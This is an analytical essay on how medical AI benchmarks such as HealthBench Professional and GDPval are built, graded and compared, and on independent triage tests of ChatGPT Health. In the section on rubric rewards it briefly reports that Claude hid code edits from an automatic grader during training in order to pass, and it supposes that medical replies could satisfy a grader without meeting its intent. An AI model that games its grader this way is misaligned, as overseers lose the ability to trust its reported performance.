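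Synduct, whose assistant DR. INFO scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, also compared a product with models on their own. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) acknowledges that the scores reflect the system's architecture and retrieval as well as the model. Such a comparison can still help a hospital choose between a product and a plain chatbot, but it is a poor guide for a company choosing a model for its own product. That company would learn more from a test that gives every model the same tools.

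Even the same tools can suit one model better than another. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, ran most of its models in seven harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. Gemini 4 Argon's scores ranged from 31.1 to 43.2 across the harnesses, and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 47.3 to 50.6. GPT-6 Astra ran only in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and its score of 48.3 is higher than Claude's in only two of the seven harnesses. The harness's effect is probably smaller for a single reply to a doctor's question than for a long engineering task, but it could easily exceed a point.

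### Reasoning effort, prompts and blocked questions

Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. According to OpenMFM's review, raising GPT-5.4's effort from the lowest level tested to the highest added 5.6 to 7.3 points on HealthBench Professional, depending on how verbose the model was told to be. Across OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, raising effort from low to high added 3.3 points on average. These gains are all several times GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7.

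Neither The Decoder's article nor OpenMFM's review gives the reasoning effort, tools or instructions that OpenAI used for the Claude, Gemini and Grok models, which readers need to interpret the scores. If Claude gains as much from extra effort as GPT-5.4 does, testing it one effort level lower could explain the whole lead. But OpenAI may just as well have run every rival at its best setting.

Settings are hard to match across models because each company decides what its own "high" effort means. *InclusionMed* reran HealthBench Professional by calling each model directly, without a product around it, and requested "high" effort from 20 models and "xhigh" from two Qwen models. Over the collaboration's five benchmarks, a task cost about 24 times as much with Kimi K3 as with GPT-5.6 Luna, although Kimi's prices per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, were only 12 to 15 times as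 high. Kimi must have used considerably more text for the same tasks at nominally the same effort. A tester could instead give each model the same budget in dollars, or run each at its maximum effort, and might get a different ranking each time.

Switching reasoning off avoids this problem but leaves others. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a new medical model, gives scores for rivals in this mode. After an adjustment for length, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 on HealthBench Professional and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8. Without the adjustment, Claude scored 67.9 and Sol would have scored about 62.3, judging by the average length of its replies. Claude's replies averaged roughly 5,500 characters and Sol's 3,100, so asking both models for concise answers in a one-line instruction might have changed which came first. Whether to include that instruction is a judgement about fairness,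 because a company building a clinical product would write one but a typical user wouldn't.

The tester also has to decide how to score questions that a provider's safety filter blocks. InclusionMed retried up to ten times and counted anything still blocked as a failure. If a filter blocks 2 per cent of the cases and the model averages 50 on the rest, its overall score falls by one point, which is nearly all of GPT-5.4's lead over Claude. A few blocked questions are quite plausible, because a third of the benchmark's cases come from doctors trying to provoke bad answers.

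### Could a 1.1-point lead be luck?

Even with perfectly matched settings, a different set of 525 cases would have produced slightly different scores. How different depends on how much a model's score varies from case to case. Suppose the standard deviation is 35 points, which is plausible because some replies meet nearly every criterion and others hardly any. The standard error of one model's average is then

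$$\frac{35}{\sqrt{525}} \approx 1.5$$

When two models are tested on separate sets of cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 2.2 points. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so if GPT-5.4 has a measured lead of 1.1 points, its true position could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1 points behind to 5.3 points ahead.

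The assumed 35 points can be checked roughly against a published result. OpenMFM gives a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the product's 15.3-point lead over physicians, so a gap this large would almost never arise by chance if the two performed equally well. In an ordinary significance test, that p-value means the gap is about 6.3 standard errors, so one standard error is about 2.4 points. The assumption gives 2.2, so 35 is about right and perhaps a little low.

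The two models answered the same cases, however, and this makes the comparison more precise. Suppose model A scores 90, 20, 60 and 35 on four cases, and model B scores 86, 21, 57 and 37. Each model's scores vary by dozens of points because some cases are much harder than others. But A's leads on the four cases are 4, −1, 3 and −2, which vary far less. A paired comparison uses these differences, so the difficulty that both models face cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores and both have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the lead over *n* cases is

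$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

For the 1.1-point lead, with σ at 35 and *n* at 525, this gives:

| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | −3.1 to 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.9 to 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 to 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 2.0 |

The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation exceeded 0.93, which would be remarkably high for models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.5, establishing a lead of this size would take about 3,900 cases. *M4Bench* could measure Claude Opus's gain to within about five points either way on only 28 tasks because it compared the scores task by task, and a model tends to succeed on the same tasks with and without a skill.

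OpenAI averaged eight replies per case, which removes much of the luck in any single reply. The 4,200 replies still cover only 525 cases, so if a doctor happened to write a case that suits GPT-5.4, all eight replies to it benefit.

In the launch results, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 appear roughly level, with 2.2 points between the highest and the lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably a little behind GPT-5.4, and Grok 4.20, 12 points behind, was clearly weaker under the settings OpenAI used. The product's 10.9-point lead over its own model is far too large to be due to chance.

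### Doctors as the human baseline

The physician baseline is the score of replies that doctors wrote for the same cases. OpenAI gave each case to a physician with relevant specialist knowledge, who had unlimited time and could use the internet and medical databases but not AI. These conditions are generous compared with an ordinary clinic, but the doctors scored 43.7, which is 15.3 points below the product and 4.4 below GPT-5.4 alone.

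OpenAI explained the main weakness of comparing AI with doctors in this way when it published the first HealthBench. Doctors don't normally answer medical questions in chat-style messages, so the test measures a kind of writing that may suit AI better, as The Decoder reported at the time.

An invented case shows how this can lower a good doctor's score. A colleague asks whether a patient whose kidney function has fallen to 28 can stay on metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors should not use below 30. The rubric gives 10 points for saying to stop it, and 5 points each for naming a suitable alternative, explaining the risk of lactic acidosis and recommending follow-up blood tests. A specialist replies, "No, stop it. Linagliptin would be fine instead." That earns 15 of 25 points, or 60 out of 100. A model that writes four paragraphs can cover every item and earn 100. The colleague already knows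 about lactic acidosis and would order the blood tests anyway, so the patient gets the same treatment after either reply.

The specialist's score also depends on agreeing with whoever wrote the rubric, and competent doctors often disagree about what belongs in one. A model that lists several reasonable options is more likely to include the one that earns credit. OpenMFM calls the baseline a "human upper bound", but one specialist's single attempt is not an upper bound. The score of a doctor who had read the criteria, or of a small team asked to be as complete as possible, would be closer to one.

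The citation results have the same problem. In 355 cases where three doctors each specified the correct sources, ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than the physicians it was compared with. A product with tools built for citation should easily outperform people who seldom add references to a message.

This explanation fits the writing and documentation scores less well. Doctors write notes and letters every working day, yet they scored 32.1 on these tasks, their lowest result of the three task types in the review. But GPT-5.4 on its own scored only 34.6, so these criteria were hard to meet without the product's setup.

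The baseline is still worth including. Specialists with unlimited time average 44 out of 100, so a score of 48 is better than it might look on its own. The selection of cases should also have helped the doctors, because OpenAI looked for cases its own models did poorly on, and nobody did the same for doctors. On difficult cases from ordinary use, the product and the doctors did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). On typical cases, the product led by 69.0 to 55.7.

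Evidence from diagnosis, a task closer to doctors' normal work, also suggests that the models' advantage isn't only a matter of writing style, since a diagnosis is right or wrong however long the answer is. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that used the records of real emergency patients. When a patient had just arrived, OpenAI's o1 named the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 to 55 per cent for two physicians. However, the physicians worked from written records without seeing the patient.

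In another part of that study, the researchers graded written explanations of clinical reasoning. The model received a perfect score in 98 per cent of cases and attending physicians in 35 per cent. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 12 to 17 for diagnosis. The tasks differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the suspicion that grading written answers exaggerates a real advantage.

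None of these figures measures what happens when a doctor uses the product, which is its purpose. OpenAI's early HealthBench experiments came closer. In September 2024, doctors working alone scored lowest, while doctors who edited replies from then-current models improved them. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians. A similar experiment with ChatGPT for Clinicians would be more useful to a hospital than the comparison of 59.0 with 43.7, because the hospital will employ doctors either way.

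### The physician panel of June 2026

In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (18 June 2026), OpenAI describes a later comparison of doctors and models that did not rely on a rubric for each case. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then judged these replies alongside replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, and from older models. The panel reviewed 3,500 replies for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions.

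The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors and the older models. It also found fewer failures in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for necessary information. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant came first in all five categories, with scores of up to 89.9 per cent.

Because people judged the replies, two of the main objections to HealthBench scores don't apply here. A model grader's preference for its own family can't explain the result, and a doctor could get credit for a sensible answer that no rubric had anticipated. Chance is probably a minor concern too. If a quarter of the 3,500 replies came from GPT-5.5 Instant, the standard error of its 89.9 per cent would be about one point, or somewhat more if many of the replies answered the same conversations.

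The result is still hard to assess from what OpenAI published. The text of the announcement leaves out how many physicians were on the panel, how OpenAI chose the conversations and whether the reviewers knew which replies came from a model. It also mentions no other company's models, so it provides no evidence of how OpenAI's models compare with them. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) describes the health evaluations in the announcement as the company's own.

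The most important factor is whether the reviewers knew who wrote each reply, because a doctor who knows that a machine wrote it might mark it more harshly, or more generously if the doctor works for the company that made the machine. Reviewers can be kept from knowing this. In the *Nature Medicine* study of clinical products, twelve clinicians reviewed answers to 100 real queries in random order without knowing which system had produced them. Blinding works less well when a human wrote some of the replies, since a long, evenly structured reply with headings is easy to recognise as a chatbot's. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having an editor put all the replies into the same format before the reviewers read them.

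## Which models lead, and how training toward the criteria affects scores

When a company's model gets the top score on the company's own test, the test may favour that model, or the model may be the best. The score alone doesn't show which, so readers also need results from tests that other people built and some knowledge of what the company trained its model to do.

### Home advantage

Home advantage is the part of a model's lead on its developer's benchmark that disappears on comparable tests built by others. If *B* is the score of the builder's model and *R* the score of a rival, then

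$$H = (B_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{own}}) - (B_{\text{outside}} - R_{\text{outside}})$$

Four invented cases show how little the result on the builder's own test settles:

| Case | Lead on own test | Lead on outside tests | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, neutral test | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Slightly better model, favourable test | +6 | +1 | +5 |
| Worse model, favourable test | −2 | −7 | +5 |
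| Better model, test made of its own failures | −2 | +3 | −5 |

Two of these developers' models each lead by six points on their developer's own benchmark, but only one of those benchmarks favored its developer's model. Two other developers' models each trail by two points, and one of them would have trailed by seven on a neutral benchmark. Whether a developer's model leads is therefore not enough to determine whether the benchmark is biased.

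Applying the formula to real benchmarks is harder because a one-point lead is larger, relative to the spread of scores, on some tests than on others. As HealthBench scores bunched together, a four-point lead went from about a quarter of a standard deviation to at least one. Dividing each lead by the standard deviation of the same group of models' scores on that test makes the two leads comparable.

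Chance is a bigger obstacle. If the lead on the builder's test and the lead on one outside test each have a standard error of 1.5 points, which is plausible for 525 cases, the standard error of the home advantage *H* is about 2.1 points. An advantage of less than four points could then easily be luck. Using ten similar outside tests would reduce the standard error only to about 1.6, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the builder's own test.

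The outside tests also have to measure similar skills. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* combines medical knowledge and clinical reasoning with work on long patient records and multi-step tasks. A model that handles long records badly would have a smaller lead there than on HealthBench, and the formula would count the difference as home advantage. Shared graders can instead make *H* too low. Many outside medical tests use OpenAI models as graders, and if those graders favour OpenAI, they raise its lead on both HealthBench and the outside tests, so the subtraction cancels the bias.

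### Who was ahead at launch

| Benchmark | Builder | Ahead at launch | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI | OpenAI's o3 (0.60) | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| GDPval | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (47.6%) | Human experts |
| ClinConsensus | Alibaba | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a Qwen model as second grader |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT-5.4, alone (48.1) and inside ChatGPT for Clinicians (59.0) | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
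| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57.3) | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI's models led on three of OpenAI's four benchmarks. If the company had an even chance of leading on each, it would lead on three or more of them 31 per cent of the time. With FrontierScience included, where GPT-5.2 finished a point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the olympiad problems, OpenAI led on four of five, and the chance of leading on at least four would be 19 per cent. Neither result is surprising, and an even chance is probably too low for a company that often has one of the strongest models.

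Companies also choose which tests to publish, so the sample is not random. Four of the five tests in the table come from one company, so the table provides almost no evidence about developers in general.

Wherever a model did the grading in the table, a model from the grader's developer led, even on Alibaba's benchmark. OpenAI lost only on GDPval, where humans graded. Biased graders would produce this pattern, but so would OpenAI having the best medical models at the time, and GDPval differs from the medical benchmarks in much more than its graders. *HealthBench-Psych*, which came after the launches, is a counterexample. GPT-4.1 graded its mental health conversations and scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 above every OpenAI model.

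### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* to measure how well models do paid professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including accountants, nurse managers and film editors, which together pay about 3 trillion dollars a year in wages.

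Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. At least three people reviewed each task. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

OpenAI graded the models on a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, comparing each model's output with a human professional's. OpenAI collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, or a full working year for one person. This helps explain why most developers use a model to do the grading.

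Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Experts rated its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. They liked its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was more accurate at following instructions and doing calculations. GPT-5 also did better on plain text, and Claude on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. If OpenAI had asked only for text, as HealthBench does, its own GPT-5 might have come first, although Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

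OpenAI gave Claude good conditions by running it through Anthropic's own app, where it could use a new feature for creating files. It gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. Conditions like these can matter as much as the model. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly and to look at its files as images before submitting them. This removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

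Human grading removes the risk that a model grader favors models from its own family, but the experts may still have guessed which model produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, because that would have changed the work being tested.

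OpenAI deserves credit for publishing GDPval results in which GPT-5 trailed Claude, because a company that released only its wins would have withheld them. The benchmark could still favour OpenAI's models, since GPT-5 might have trailed by even more on an outside test of the same kind of work.

Rerunning GDPval cheaply means replacing its human expert graders with a model. OpenAI trained a grading model that agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, but it still recommends human grading. The 66 per cent average could hide a bias towards one company's models. Because the 220 tasks are public, other people can use a different grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In a check, Gemini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini agreed with each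 other on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of grader, but models can share mistakes, so it doesn't replace a comparison with experts.

### HealthBench Professional after its release

OpenAI's narrow lead on HealthBench Professional did not last long on the public leaderboards. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, listed four models for the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 66.0, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 55.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant with 38.4. All four scores were self-reported, and the site had verified none of them. GPT-5.5 Instant is the model in free ChatGPT, so these scores do not compare the two companies' best models.

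Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model, gives a raw score of 73.4 and a length-adjusted score of 59.8. At the benchmark's rate of 0.00294 points per character, the 13.6-point penalty implies that replies averaged about 6,600 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. A leaderboard that mixed raw and adjusted scores could not rank models reliably, and LLM Reference treats the adjusted score as the comparable one. The card also gives Claude Opus 4.8 a raw score of 60.3, while LLM Stats lists 55.8. The difference could come from the length adjustment, a different effort setting or a different grader.

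Anthropic also replaced the grader, using its own Claude Opus 4.8 where OpenAI had used GPT-5.4. The conflict of interest in the grading therefore moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed this and the rest of its method: maximum reasoning effort, five runs, no tools and no special instructions. Pombal and colleagues found little self-preference in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but they did not test Opus 4.8.

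The technical report on KMed-31B has the two companies' models side by side, with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Reported by | Raw score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KMed-31B report | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | KMed-31B report | about 62.3 | 59.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude by 1.3 points in the KMed-31B report, which treated both models alike. That lead, like the one at launch, could be chance. Comparing Anthropic's 59.8 with the 59.1 for Sol would instead put Claude ahead. Any advantage OpenAI gets from having built this benchmark has not been enough to put its models clearly ahead of Anthropic's.

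Companies can also improve their scores by testing repeatedly on the same public cases. Another leaderboard, Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, ranked TietAI's diagnostic system MDIA first in May 2026. It lists three versions of MDIA, which scored 57.75, 61.66 and 62.72. The last gain, about one point, is small enough to be chance, and a company that keeps the best of several versions will tend to keep one that scored well by chance. The full gain of five points is probably too large to be chance alone. Some of it may come from better medical reasoning and some from a closer fit to these 525 cases.

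### How criteria become training rewards

Adjusting a system by hand after each score is slow. Reinforcement learning automates the process. A model produces replies, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Medical advice can't be checked that way, but a model can grade it against a rubric instead.

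Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked out a version of this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. For a question *x* and a reply *y*, with weight *w* for each criterion and *c* equal to 1 if the reply meets it, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This is almost the same as HealthBench's scoring rule, except that Gunjal and colleagues word penalties positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a reply earns credit for avoiding a fault. They also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give the reply a single mark, which worked slightly better.

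In each round, the model under training writes 16 replies to the same question, and the grader assigns a reward to each. The training method, called GRPO, compares every reward with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes replies like that one more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. The criteria don't have to be included in the model's input. Over thousands of questions, the model learns whatever they have in common.

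The earlier example of the feverish child, with its two sets of points for the same criteria, shows what this does to a model's habits. Suppose the model writes four replies:

| Reply | Reward if asking matters most | Compared with average | Reward if completeness matters most | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the weight, lists warning signs | 0.68 | +0.10 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
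| Gives dose, daily maximum and warning signs | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.86 | +0.32 |
| Lists warning signs only | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.23 | −0.32 |
| Asks for the weight, gives dose and warning signs | 0.86 | +0.28 | 0.73 | +0.18 |

With one set of points, training encourages the short reply that asks for the weight, and with the other it discourages that reply. If a developer trains its model with one set and then writes a benchmark with similar criteria, the model will already tend to reply in the way the benchmark rewards, even if it was never trained on any of the test cases.

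### Higher scores without leaked answers

Leakage is a separate problem, in which the test cases or their answers end up in the training data or a model can look them up. Developers take some precautions. For BrowseComp, a test of web search, Anthropic blocked a list of web pages that included OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a collection that also contains HealthBench's scoring code. Such measures don't prevent training on similar criteria, which requires no leaked material.

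Gunjal and colleagues measured how much a model can gain in this way. They set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 of the others. Only the training method varied:

| What the model learned from | Score on the 1,000 unseen conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| The grader's overall mark | 23.9 |
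| The grader's mark, given a reference answer for comparison | 31.7 |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| HealthBench's own criteria, written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A model trained on the physicians' criteria scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on an overall mark, and it had seen none of the test conversations. The difference is about ten times GPT-5.4's lead over Claude at launch on HealthBench Professional, though a small model with a low score has far more room to improve than a leading one.

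Criteria that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' own, since the difference of 1.1 points on 1,000 conversations could be chance. This suggests that a developer doesn't gain much by having the original criteria to train on, because a competitor with good reference answers could apparently write its own. But every method in the table used HealthBench conversations, so the experiment can't measure how much training on that kind of conversation helps.

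Gunjal and colleagues also trained the model on 20,000 medical questions from other collections, using criteria written by GPT-4o. Its HealthBench score was up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than after training on overall marks, so a score of 20 could rise to about 26. A large gain therefore does not require training on material from the benchmark.

Some of these gains may have little to do with better advice, because GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards during training and graded the trained models in the main tests. The models may have learned to write replies that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Regrading the same replies with another company's model would show how much of the gain depends on the grader. In a related experiment, the model scored 37.2 when it trained on complete rubrics and 34.9 when it trained only on the essential criteria, while removing the penalties made no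 difference. These results fit the earlier finding that models lose most of their points by leaving things out.

Models under training can also learn to satisfy a grader without doing what the grader is meant to check. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude, in some of its training exercises, hid code edits from the automatic grader to pass. In medicine, a reply might say that the child's weight is important but recommend a dose without waiting to learn it, and a hurried grader would mark the criterion as met.

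### Whether the gains carry over

Training towards criteria isn't cheating. If the criteria describe good medical advice, a developer should want its model to meet them, and patients benefit. The effect on home advantage depends on how much of the gain appears elsewhere. Suppose training raises a model's score on its developer's benchmark by *g* points and its score on comparable outside tests by a fraction *κ* of that. If the rival stays the same, home advantage grows by

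$$\Delta H = (1 - \kappa)\, g$$

If a model gains ten points and *κ* is 1, its home advantage doesn't change, because the model has improved equally everywhere. If *κ* is 0.6, the advantage grows by four points.

The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments don't provide a value of *κ* for medicine. Besides HealthBench, the only test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, training with rubrics beat training on overall marks by up to 7 per cent in relative terms, which Gunjal and colleagues take as a sign that the skills generalise beyond tests with rubrics. But they had built a separate set of 20,000 science questions to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects. The result shows that training with rubrics can also help on multiple-choice questions, but not that a model trained for HealthBench gives better answers on another medical test.

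*κ* is unlikely to be close to 0. Most of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional follow published guidelines, so a model that learns to mention a drug interaction for one benchmark should get credit for it on any other. Preferences on which doctors differ, such as how many questions to ask before answering, probably carry over less well, because other physicians may have written criteria that favor the opposite. Running the trained Qwen models on a medical benchmark whose physicians OpenAI neither recruited nor briefed would give a first estimate of *κ*.

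### What rivals gain from a public release

When OpenAI released HealthBench, it gave every competitor the conversations and criteria to train on. Scale AI's experiment shows how readily others can use them. A public release therefore reduces the builder's advantage but makes everyone's score harder to interpret. Widespread training of this kind may be one reason HealthBench scores have moved closer together, though general progress could also explain this.

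A benchmark's builder has the criteria months before anyone else, knows what instructions the physicians received, and may also keep a large stock of unused cases. OpenAI chose the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional from 15,079 candidates. If even half of the 14,554 unused cases have usable rubrics, OpenAI has about 14 times as much unpublished material as it published, from the same physicians working to the same instructions. It could train on all of it without using any test cases. A rival training for this benchmark would have only the 525 public cases, and using those would make its own score unreliable.

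It is only a suspicion that OpenAI has used the leftover cases in this way, but the method is well documented. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. It also cites work in which a mix of rubric rewards and checkable answers did better than either alone. But *Rubrics as Rewards* shows what one company achieved with a small open model, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 or GPT-6 Astra.

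Developers' general statements about training data don't show whether a model was trained on medical rubrics. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 learned from public and private datasets and from synthetic data generated by other models, among other sources. That description would fit a model trained on thousands of medical rubrics or on none. A developer could resolve most of the doubt about its own benchmark by disclosing whether the physicians, criteria or grader behind the test were also involved in training the model.

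## What independent tests of the same models find

A developer that publishes benchmark scores usually claims that its model is good at the job and that it is better than its rivals. An outside test can support one claim without the other. For instance, if every leading model gave safe medical advice, a test would confirm the first claim for all the developers without showing that any model was better than the others.

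Outside tests generally show that recent models are much better than those of 2024, but they also reveal dangerous mistakes that average scores hide. The evidence for any particular ranking of the leading models is much weaker.

### A triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team based mainly at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

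The team wrote 30 cases from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians, who were also authors of the study, independently used clinical guidelines to choose the right level of urgency for each of the resulting 60 cases, and they agreed closely. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

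The team then ran every case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels each time. These are the results for the 30 cases with a single right answer:

| Right answer | Cases | Responses | Correct |
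|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52 per cent), meaning it chose a less urgent level than the physicians did. In these responses, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

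The 52 per cent comes from two illnesses. ChatGPT Health undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In one asthma response it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then understated its importance. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it undertriaged none of 128 responses. Across both sets, it undertriaged 33 of 192 responses, or 17 per cent. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose the illnesses, but the results do show that it could miss the same emergency repeatedly.

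The study also looked at a banner that directs users to a suicide helpline. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without test results and in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal blood tests, which had no bearing on the danger. Seven such cases were tested in 14 versions, and the banner appeared for only four of those versions. The blood test finding depends less on medical opinion than the asthma result does, since few doctors would argue that a normal thyroid test makes a helpline unnecessary.

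OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It added that it continuously updates the model. Both points have some merit. The prompt told the product to pick a level even if it would normally ask a question first, which real patients don't do. Models also change quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested chatbots with users who were developing delusions, reports that one model's behaviour reversed completely between two tests two months apart through the same API. But a later update is not evidence that the January product was safe, and OpenAI would need to rerun the cases to show that it had fixed the fault.

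### The same 60 cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested OpenAI's first objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic version of each case, in which the patient is a white man, friends make no comment and there is no obstacle to care. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia.

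They ran each case with the original prompt and in three other formats. The first left out the instructions about how to answer, so the model replied in its own words. The second also reworded the case as a patient might put it, without changing any facts. The third kept the patient's wording but asked for a single-letter answer. A second physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

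| Model | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.7% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.3% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.8% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 77.5% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
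| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| *Emergencies undertriaged, all models* | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The rate of undertriage tripled between the first format and the third, and letting models answer freely raised it, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. This is probably because the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". In their free answers, the models typically told the asthma patient to be seen the same day, at urgent care or an emergency department. Two model graders had to assign this advice to one of the four levels and chose 24 to 48 hours. About 60 per cent of free answers also made the advice conditional, for example on a blood sugar reading, and a test that ends after one reply can't score what the model would have said next.

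Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the 52 per cent comes from how the study measured triage. They add that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. They also withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation rescues the models' triage.

The physician who audited the re-test did not agree that the patient in the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay. Some of the measured error may therefore be disagreement between doctors.

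One result is harder to explain by the format. Given the original prompt for the asthma case with test results, the six models recommended the emergency department in all 12 responses. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. Some of its 16 prompts included reassurance from a friend or other additions that the six models were not given, but it also gave the less urgent answer to the basic version. ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, so a patient using it in January may have received worse advice about this case than OpenAI's larger models would have given.

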